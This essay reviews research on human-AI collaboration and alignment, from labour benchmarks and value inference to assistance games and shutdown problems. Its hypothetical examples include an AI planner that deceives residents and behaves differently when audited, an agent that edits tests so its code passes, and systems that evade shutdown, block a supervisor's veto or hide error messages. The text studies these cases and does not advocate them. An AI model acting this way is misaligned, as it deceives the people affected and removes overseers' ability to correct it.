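The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), is the most direct measure of whether AI can take over paid work, and it is the kind of test that Kulveit and colleagues want to supplement. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents the same briefs that freelancers had received for real projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Human evaluators then judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

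The share of projects that AI completed acceptably rose from one in forty to two in five in about a year. A client who sent out ten projects could now expect about four acceptable results, but would have to inspect all ten to find them. Inspection is easy for a short animation but hard for drawings of a staircase that has to bear weight, so the score probably overstates how much of this work a client without expertise could safely hand over. The index also doesn't measure how well a freelancer using the model would do, because it compares AI only with the work that professionals originally delivered.

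The evidence from AI research is more dramatic and harder to interpret. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR got an unusually close look inside a frontier company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

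Much of the public case for this estimate depends on one number from METR. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. They tentatively guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

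Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence its staff found most informative, and that Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping competitors. Evidence from publicly available models supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that the abilities AI research needs are improving fast, and adds that they are becoming harder to measure.

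Even taken at face value, the doubled pace in the assessment is that of a company full of researchers who direct agents, not of AI working without people. An advocate of hybrid intelligence could fairly claim it as a success for human-AI teams. But *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees did. It also reports that output per employee rose as people adopted the tools, and that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring.

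Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for human input. This could mean that people supply something the agents lack, or equally that the agents are waiting for someone to click "approve". The figure includes both kinds of waiting, and only the first would be a reason to keep the person.

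### A position between the two camps

Some researchers expect rapid progress in AI but doubt that it will quickly remake working life. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) classify views by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. One group expects superintelligence to remove every bottleneck, a view the paper attributes to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The opposite group treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both AI and the bottlenecks seriously, and have founded a research organisation to do so.

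Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, partly because of regulation and safety risks. They want to ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, a question that someone sceptical of the grand predictions might not go on to ask. On this account, even a system that could do all of a pharmaceutical scientist's work would not replace her until her company, its regulators and its insurers had reorganised, which leaves time to decide how they should do it.

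This gives the hybrid intelligence programme less support than it may seem to. Kapoor and colleagues do not argue that people should stay in every job. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which replace the driver outright, because they consider the cars safer. They would presumably judge an augmented scientist and an automated laboratory by which produced better medicine at an acceptable risk.

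They also dispute how much AI can do alone. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. This is compatible with METR's finding, which is about well-specified tasks. The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with their claim. Its projects have clear briefs, but people judge the results by eye and no program can check them. Scores there have still risen steeply. The chasm may be real for research, where choosing the question is much of the work, but narrower for commissioned work, where the client has already chosen it.

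### What people do with the models

The best record of how people divide work with AI is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models. For these reports, Claude itself classifies large samples of anonymised conversations. "Augmentation" covers conversations in which the user learns something, works through a task with Claude over several rounds or gets feedback on their own work. "Automation" covers those in which the user contributes little beyond the request. The largest category of automation is "directive" use, in which Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth.

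Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of the index, gives the following history for Claude.ai, its chat service:

| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use (part of automation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Collaboration overtook automation again in November 2025, possibly because Anthropic had added features, such as persistent memory, that encourage people to keep working with Claude. But Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is towards automation and that the August figures exaggerated its speed.

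Later editions do not usefully extend this series. The latest, from June 2026, gives no overall split, so the newest figure for augmentation is a year old and covers only one company's chat service, Claude.ai. That figure may also overstate how collaborative Claude's use is overall. The Decoder, reporting on the edition based on data from February 2026, notes that coding was moving from the chat service to the API, which lets software call Claude directly. If the most automated work leaves Claude.ai, the share of augmentation there can rise while Claude's work as a whole becomes more automated.

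Outside chat, automation was already much more common than collaboration in 2025. Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation in its September 2025 report. An earlier study of 500,000 coding interactions found that 79% of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, were automation, compared with 49% on Claude.ai. So people work *with* these models slightly more often than they delegate to them in chat, but not in the products that companies build into their operations.

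The line between automation and augmentation is also less clear than the names suggest. If a user has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual version, the June edition counts this as automation, because she is only giving feedback on Claude's work. It would count as augmentation if she and Claude revised the email together. And people are often involved in "automated" work. An Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week, about half a working week, directing the tool.

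A more serious problem is that classifying individual conversations can miss job losses. Suppose an editor discusses every paragraph of a newsletter with Claude, and her employer then decides not to hire the junior writer who used to draft it. Every conversation counts as augmentation, yet the junior writer's job is gone. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) therefore propose judging whole workflows. On their definition, AI augments work only if it still creates value once all the checking and repair is counted, leaves people with meaningful control, and makes clear who is responsible for errors. It must also preserve opportunities to learn, routes into the profession and a sense of purpose. The newsletter workflow doesn't meet this definition because it removes a route into the profession.

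Few companies collect the evidence that this standard demands. The available figures suggest that firms reorganise work more often than they dismiss people. Wu and colleagues cite a Singaporean survey in which 18.9% of firms reported redesigning roles and 6.2% reported cutting headcount. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies chose to buy Claude, so they are not a representative sample. Reduced hiring is also a form of replacement, and it shows up slowly in headcounts because the people it affects never joined the firm.

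Many users hope to have meaningful work and also want AI to automate part of their jobs. The June edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) reports on a survey that asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an AI-shaped economy would look like in ten years. Over half described some form of meaningful work with AI or a career that still mattered, and just over half hoped AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs.

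### Companies that promise collaboration

A few well-funded companies have announced aims closer to those of the Dutch programme. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a promise to build systems that work with people, rather than focus only on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, released that October, lets developers adapt openly available models to their own purposes. They can use it just as well to train agents that work alone as ones that work with people.

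Humans&, a start-up whose founders include former researchers at Anthropic and xAI, raised $480 million in January 2026 to build AI that helps people work together. It had no product on the market, so investors were backing its aim and its founders' reputations.

Microsoft is by far the largest company to make such a promise. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed highly capable systems that stay within set limits and serve people, rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. One of his main examples is medical diagnosis, where a system can be "humanist" in his sense, meaning controlled and beneficial, and still do the diagnostician's job. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, chooses the questions and tests in simulated cases and makes the diagnosis itself. The company has compared its accuracy with that of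 physicians but has not measured how well physicians do when they use it.

### The same model in two jobs

The June edition of the Economic Index contains good evidence that how people use a model depends on more than the model itself. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work). About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude in Claude Code on the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt.

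When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, a gap of 0.26 points remained, so the difference is not only due to Claude Code sessions running on Anthropic's most capable models more often. Users were not randomly assigned to products, so people who like to delegate may be choosing Claude Code. Either way, some people use the same model to help them write an article, and others use it to write the article for them.

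A model keeps what it learned in training whether it is used to assist people or to replace them. If automatically scored programming tasks taught it to put passing the tests ahead of fixing the program, neither a friendlier chat interface nor a company's stated belief in collaboration will remove that tendency.

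## What does each community mean by alignment?

An AI system can act against people's wishes because it misunderstands them, or because it understands them and pursues something else. Alignment researchers in the hybrid intelligence programme mostly try to prevent misunderstandings and to reconcile people who want different things. Frontier AI companies work on these problems too, but they also use "alignment" for the problem of systems that understand what people want and pursue something else. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve "misalignment" for roughly that case.

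In the programme's 2020 agenda, Akata and colleagues wrote that a "lack of alignment with human values" was increasingly affecting people. They mentioned fake news, Facebook messages that led to ethnic and religious violence, and large-scale manipulation of elections, and connected these harms with systems whose designers had not considered fairness, accountability or transparency. A recommendation system that spreads a rumour because angry people click on it fits this description, even if its goal of getting clicks is exactly what its owner wanted.

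Researchers outside the programme do not agree on a definition either. McKinlay and colleagues found that definitions in the 172 papers they reviewed were diverse and often shallow, and some papers had none. Some researchers use "alignment" to mean that people and machines should maximise compatible mathematical objectives, while others mean that a system should prefer the right norms. McKinlay and colleagues' own definition, which is close to the programme's usage, is an ongoing process in which people and autonomous agents put abstract values into practice, within the cognitive limits of both and despite conflicting demands from different groups.

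### Design for values

Akata and colleagues recommend "design for values", a family of methods for turning moral values into technical requirements. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes the main tool of these methods, a values hierarchy. Designers start with a value and expand it into norms, which are properties the technology should have to support that value. They then turn each norm into a requirement that engineers can implement.

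For example, software that scores video interviews with job applicants might be designed around the value of non-discrimination. One norm might then be that an applicant's accent must not affect the score, and a possible requirement is that the software scores a written transcript instead of the recording. Each level serves the one above it, so anyone who dislikes the transcript requirement can ask which value it serves.

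These steps are not logical deductions. Another team could accept the same norm but adjust the scores instead, and a transcript may still reveal an applicant's background through her word choice. At every level, designers therefore consult the people affected. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that translating values into requirements needs more research.

The method works best for requirements that engineers can implement directly in code, such as removing the sound from a recording. If the system must be honest with applicants, they may have to train a model to be honest, and they can't use a values hierarchy to check whether the training worked.

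### Inferring what people value

Designers usually consult small groups, which is a problem for a city or a country. In *value inference*, software helps to work out the values of many people from what they do and say. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide this into three steps:

1. *Identification* finds the values that matter in a particular context.
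2. *Estimation* works out how each person ranks them.
3. *Aggregation* combines the individual rankings into one for the group.

Context matters because someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Liscio (2023) also presented the framework at the HHAI conference, and argued that software cannot identify people's value preferences alone because people are often unaware of them until something makes them reflect.

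*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tests the estimation step on a real consultation. In spring 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents about its energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, and 876 gave written reasons. The test used the five values that came up most often in these reasons, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination.

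To estimate a ranking from choices, they made a table of which values were relevant to which options. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 of the written reasons for that option mentioned it. A person's score for a value was the total points she gave to the options it was relevant to.

Suppose a resident called Femke gives 70 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. She writes only one comment, about the first option: "We should decide for ourselves what goes on our roofs." With just two of the values, the calculation looks like this:

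| | Femke's points | Cost-effectiveness | Self-determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inhabitants do it themselves | 70 | relevant | relevant |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 30 | relevant | not relevant |
| **Score from choices alone** | | **100** | **70** |
| **Score after reading her comment** | | **30** | **70** |

Femke's choices suggest she cares most about cost-effectiveness, but her comment mentions only self-determination. One of the methods Liscio and colleagues tested resolves such conflicts in favour of the comment. It assumes the table was wrong about her, stops counting her 70 points towards cost-effectiveness, and recalculates, which puts self-determination first.

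This rule draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that to value something is, in part, to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If Femke cared about cost, she should have brought it up. But people leave out reasons that seem obvious or embarrassing, and software can misread a comment. Liscio and colleagues therefore want the software to ask people like Femke whether it interpreted their comments correctly. Their strategy for deciding whom to ask first did no better than picking people at random.

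The estimates did better. Two human judges read participants' choices and comments and compared pairs of values. Where the judges agreed, combining the methods matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as using choices alone. But choices alone are a weak baseline here, because cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so that method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, whatever they chose. Comments alone did almost as well as the combination. The judges agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. The study is good evidence that software should use people's stated reasons, but it doesn't show that software can reliably identify what they value.

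Even perfect estimates still have to be combined. Suppose three residents rate the importance of the landscape at 2, 2 and 8 out of 10. A utilitarian rule minimises the total distance from everyone's rating and gives 2, while an egalitarian rule minimises the largest distance and gives 5. If the third resident exaggerates and says 10, the egalitarian result rises to 6 and the utilitarian one stays at 2. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can have a large effect on an egalitarian result, which is a drawback of protecting minorities this way. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) instead proposes that a society can have several value systems for different groups rather than a single compromise.

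Liscio and colleagues also describe a hypothetical citizen, Amber, whose estimated values differ from the group's. Her software agent investigates whether it misread her behaviour, whether the list of values is incomplete, or whether she disputes how the group's ranking was calculated. It might ask why she supported a particular proposal. Amber may still be in the minority afterwards, but she will have had a chance to correct any mistakes.

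Making a decision takes more than a ranking of values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that value inference does not cover learning how well a given decision serves a value. For example, a council that knows its residents put the landscape first must still work out which of two wind farms would spoil it less.

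### Meaningful human control

The programme's researchers have also helped to develop *meaningful human control*, an account of who should answer for what an AI system does. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons, as a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand its capabilities, its possible effects and their moral significance.

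Engineers need something more specific, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties and applies them to a self-driving car supervised by a driver and to software that scores job interviews.

| Property | Car | Interview software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designers define what the system *ought* to do as well as what it can do | They consider safety, travel time and the independence of older people | They consider discrimination and applicants' control over how they present themselves |
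| People and AI have compatible representations of the task and each other | Driver and car agree on which of them is in control | Applicants, employer and software mean the same thing by "teamwork" |
| People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility | The car warns the driver early enough for her to act | The manager takes a real part in assessing candidates |
| Records and explanations link the system's actions to responsible people | After stopping at an accident, the car reminds the driver of her duty to help | Explanations connect a score to the applicant's performance and the needs of the job |

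Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four necessary but not sufficient. People who fully control a system can still use it unethically.

The most demanding property concerns ability and authority. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who approves whatever list the software produces formally has the final say but has no real control. Taken strictly, this rule is awkward for AI that is more capable than its supervisors, because if nobody can judge the AI's work, nobody can properly take responsibility for it, and the organisation should not use it for that job. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that people may decide an AI agent is unacceptable in some contexts.

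### When the system already knows

Suppose Súdwest-Fryslân uses an AI planner that developers trained on residents' approval of its plans. The planner correctly infers how much residents care about the landscape, and that inference helps it work out what to hide. It learns to draw each wind farm from the angle that hides the most turbines.

Alignment researchers often distinguish *outer alignment*, specifying the right purpose, from *inner alignment*, getting the system to adopt that purpose robustly. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024) treats these as separate challenges. The planner's developers failed at outer alignment because approval was a poor target. If they had chosen a better target, the planner might still have learned a proxy for it. Design for values and value inference help developers choose the target, but help much less with getting the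 system to adopt it.

Neither the 2020 agenda nor the papers on value inference and meaningful human control described above discuss a system like the planner. Liscio and colleagues discuss manipulation, but they mean people who mislead their software agents. Some of the programme's central papers therefore leave out agents that mislead people, though other researchers in the programme may have studied them.

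A planner that hides turbines from people who care about the landscape is by definition not under meaningful human control, because it is not tracking their reasons. But the definition helps only once someone has noticed the omission. A planner that drew accurate pictures whenever an auditor was looking would appear to meet the tracking condition.

Virginia Dignum, Holger Hoos and their co-authors on the agenda were still concerned about powerful machines. They all put their names to the statement that "we do not want to be ruled by machines and their decisions". Their remedy was for people and machines to solve problems together. Dignum had earlier argued, in *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), that a system must consider the moral consequences of its actions to be safe. But a system that considers these consequences can still choose a harmful action.

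*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects value inference with the "value learning problem" that Nate Soares described in the AI safety literature. Soares's original paper warned that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Researchers can therefore share the term "value learning" while worrying about different failures.

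The difference affects how much we can expect from collaboration. The undated talk *Hybrid Intelligence: First-Rate Humans, Not Second-Class Robots* suggests that hybrid intelligence may overcome the value-alignment problem, which its abstract describes as satisfying human preferences that people often cannot express or agree on. Continual interaction is a promising remedy for that problem because people can correct misunderstandings as they arise. It helps much less with the planner, because more interaction would give the planner more practice at winning approval.

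### Is alignment a new problem?

Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, argues that alignment is just a type of human-centred computing, a field that studies how to fit technology to people. For over 40 years, its researchers have asked which people a technology should serve, how to find out what they want and how stable their wishes are. Gilbert's case is strong for value inference, which raises the same questions.

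However, Gilbert limits the claim to what he calls the "sensible kind" of alignment. He sets aside the circles where the term first became prominent, which he describes as "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters". His argument therefore doesn't show that human-centred computing already covers the problem of a system that understands people and works against them.

His half-joking equation makes the gap easier to see. It uses a *loss function*, which measures how badly an AI serves a particular human want, and defines human-centred computing as choosing the AI with the lowest total loss over everything people want. But developers can't choose an AI this way, because they have to train one and can measure its loss only in the situations they test. A system that behaves differently in other situations can have a low measured loss even if its total loss is high.

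Shen and colleagues reviewed over 400 papers, mainly from January 2019 to January 2024, and concluded that researchers too often treat alignment as something developers do to an AI once. They propose *bidirectional alignment*, in which developers fit AI to people while people learn to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI. Unlike Gilbert, they include inner alignment and existential risk among the challenges.

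They also distinguish several targets that the word "alignment" can refer to. If a smoker tells an assistant to order cigarettes, ordering them follows her *instructions* and probably the *preferences* her behaviour reveals, but it may go against what she would *desire* if fully informed, and against her *interests*. Shen and colleagues choose *values* as the target, meaning what the AI morally ought to do as individuals or society define it. This leaves open whose definition counts, so they draw on methods for combining different people's views.

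People can adapt to an AI assistant for better or worse. The pharmaceutical scientist who learns which kinds of paper her assistant misreads supervises it better. She would also be adapting if she got used to finding the failed trial on the last page and stopped complaining. Both changes would reduce friction, so a measure of alignment based on smooth cooperation could count her lowered standards as progress.

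A similar risk arises in organisations. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a system's norms in balance with its members' values by refining the norms and influencing the values. Influencing values needs safeguards, because a company could remove a misalignment by persuading people to want what its software already does.

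### Measuring alignment before work begins

*Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (Metzger, 2026) shows how alignment in the programme's sense could be tested in software teams where AI agents work beside human programmers. Metzger defines alignment as the degree to which an agent's scope, potential actions, outputs and constraints match people's expectations and the project's rules. Evaluators could estimate it from the agent's specification and prompts before the agent does any work.

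Under the proposed criteria, a good specification makes clear what information an agent needs, which tasks it has, when it may act alone, and when and how it should involve a person. It should also make the agent's errors easy to isolate and understand. Metzger plans to check whether different evaluators give the same scores and whether high scores predict good collaboration once the team is working, but has no results yet. A quick review of earlier work found few alignment measures designed for software engineering, and none with an operational definition.

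Such a test could catch a badly designed role with little effort. If a specification leaves out when an agent may change the customer database, the team can fix that before anything goes wrong. But a specification only describes what people told the agent to do. An agent told never to edit the software tests could get a perfect score and then edit them to make its program pass. The planned monitoring of teams at work might reveal this, if it records the right actions.

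### How separate are the researchers?

The closest large-scale evidence concerns a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to filter the matches. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers in the set.

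They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were linked by a chain of no more than five co-authorships, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels had been random. This gap is real but moderate. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had published work that matched both sets of keywords.

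Roytburg and Miller also call the links between safety and ethics research fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the division between the fields.

These figures measure co-authorship, not how much the two literatures cite each other. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of intellectual influence. Researchers who never write together may still read each other's work. The figures are also only indirect evidence about hybrid intelligence, because the 12 conferences do not include HHAI or AAMAS, the conference on autonomous agents where Liscio and colleagues published their framework for value inference.

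Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Critics of safety research say speculation about catastrophe takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics research say demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to act on. Value inference partly addresses the charge of vagueness by turning a dispute about values into rankings and distances that a programmer can compute.

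Some people now work with both communities. Employees of OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind helped organise a workshop on bidirectional alignment for CHI 2026, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) say in their workshop proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, that the human-computer interaction community's voice has been "notably absent" from the growing number of alignment workshops. An earlier workshop in the series, at the machine learning conference ICLR, received more than 100 submissions. The themes for 2026 were the choice of values, interfaces for steering AI, evaluation, and how people and AI change together. None was specifically about a system that understands the chosen values and acts against them.

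## Does rewarding a system for helping give it the right goals?

Value inference can improve a system's estimate of what people want, but it gives the system no reason to act on that estimate. In 2016, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described a system that would have such a reason. It is rewarded only for how well things turn out by one person's standards, which it has to discover. Asking her questions and accepting her corrections both help it earn the reward, so it has a reason to do them. This is the best formal argument that designing AI as a collaborator changes the alignment problem.

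### A goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation, human action and robot action. This function depends on a quantity, θ (theta), that encodes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only probabilities for its possible values. Both players receive the same reward, and each tries to maximise the expected total over time.

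In the game, the robot tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If she heads for the coffee machine every morning, the robot tries to make sure that she gets coffee, whereas a robot that adopted her goals would try to get coffee for itself.

Earlier methods inferred people's goals by watching them work as if they were alone. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.51. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot with no prior idea of her taste would learn from this only that she prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each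 instead, the robot infers that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

Nobody has to reward the human for teaching or the robot for learning, because both behaviours follow from the reward they share. Researchers in the hybrid intelligence programme hope for something similar when they describe people and machines negotiating their goals.

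### Why the robot would let her switch it off

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. As Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley researchers, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent uncertain about its goal can have a reason to let a person switch it off.

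In their game, the robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the person, U. It can act immediately without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities. If the person is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

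Suppose the pharmaceutical scientist's assistant has drafted an email asking an outside author for unpublished data. Sending it is worth +10 if she is happy for the author to learn about the compound and −20 if she is not. The assistant puts the chance that she is happy at 0.6. Sending the email without asking her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking her first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will block the email if she objects.

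Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, and after months of working with her, the assistant puts the chance that she is happy at 90%.

| Chance that the email is good for her | Send without asking | Ask a person who never errs | Ask a person who errs 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |

With both changes, sending is worth 7 and asking is worth 6.8, so the assistant no longer has an incentive to ask. Either change alone would leave that incentive in place. When the assistant's confidence is 0.9, asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor errs less than about 18% of the time. That limit falls as the assistant becomes more confident, and at 0.99 it is just under 2%.

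Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err less often when more is at stake, but find the same tension between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. The robot should sometimes override the person, as in their example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, who should not have an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accordingly calls for systems that respect shutdown requests in specified circumstances rather than always. The specification would have to exclude requests from the toddler but include those from a competent adult, even one the system outperforms.

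A robot is most useful when its uncertainty about people's preferences matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. A robot that is too uncertain can't pick a sensible action to propose. A designer who wants more deference than the evidence justifies has to accept a less useful robot.

### Learning enough to stop asking

In this game, the assistant can learn more about what the scientist wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide. In the email example, with the chance back at 0.6, the assistant could block her veto, read her old correspondence until it knew her view for certain, and send the email only if she would approve. That plan is worth 6, the same as asking a perfect supervisor and more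 than the 3.2 from asking one who errs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the general difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. Once a system has learned everything it expects to learn from people, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to them.

If the system has learned correctly, this may be harmless, because it will do what the person wants and her veto would only add her mistakes. The danger is that the system has finished learning and is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a person can know a crucial fact that the system lacks. The scientist may have heard yesterday that the author has joined a competitor, so the assistant should ask her even if it understands her preferences perfectly.

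Carey (2017) constructed such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* ("CIRL" is the original name for assistance games). A system chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the system calculates 2 or 54. The faulty system can still learn θ from the person's instructions, but the risky option looks better for both values of θ, so telling the system to stop doesn't change its choice.

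The error and the bad value of θ coincide 5% of the time, causing a loss of 50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the person can gain in all the other cases together. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey a shutdown command, she can order the safe option and shut the system down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the faulty system can find a route on which nobody has the chance to shut it down, it takes that route and the losses return.

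Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so they aren't evidence of how often programmers make such errors. The example is still a fair test, because people need an off switch mainly when the designers have made a mistake. Carey would rather depend on one small, verified shutdown module than on getting an entire model of human values right.

*Human Control* (2023) later proved that an assistance-game agent respects shutdown requests under four conditions. The agent must be able to work out the person's values with certainty from what it observes, and it must control whether it shuts down. It must also know everything the person has observed, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions answer Carey in principle, but when they hold, the person can tell the agent almost nothing new, so they guarantee obedience only when it is least useful to people.

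The assumption that the human is rational is easier to relax. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to compute the robot's best strategy without it. Designers can therefore use a more realistic model of human behavior, although a wrong model of someone's mistakes can mislead the system as badly as a wrong model of her values.

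### Helping by hiding information

People also rarely see everything a system has access to. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that perfectly shared a person's goal would ever hide information from her.

The best assistant would often reveal its own failures. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine that keeps no record of errors unless the assistant turns one on, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 to the user if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a record, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she would skip it and get 0. With a record, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. Earlier work by Leon Lang and colleagues had shown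 that an assistant trained on human approval can have an incentive to hide error messages.

However, Emmons and colleagues found three situations in which a perfectly aligned assistant hides things from the user. In the first, the assistant knows which of ten versions of a program will work on the user's machine but has no way to tell her, so it removes the others from the list she sees. Nobody would much mind this. If she knows that the assistant filters the list this way, she learns more from the short list than she would from the full one.

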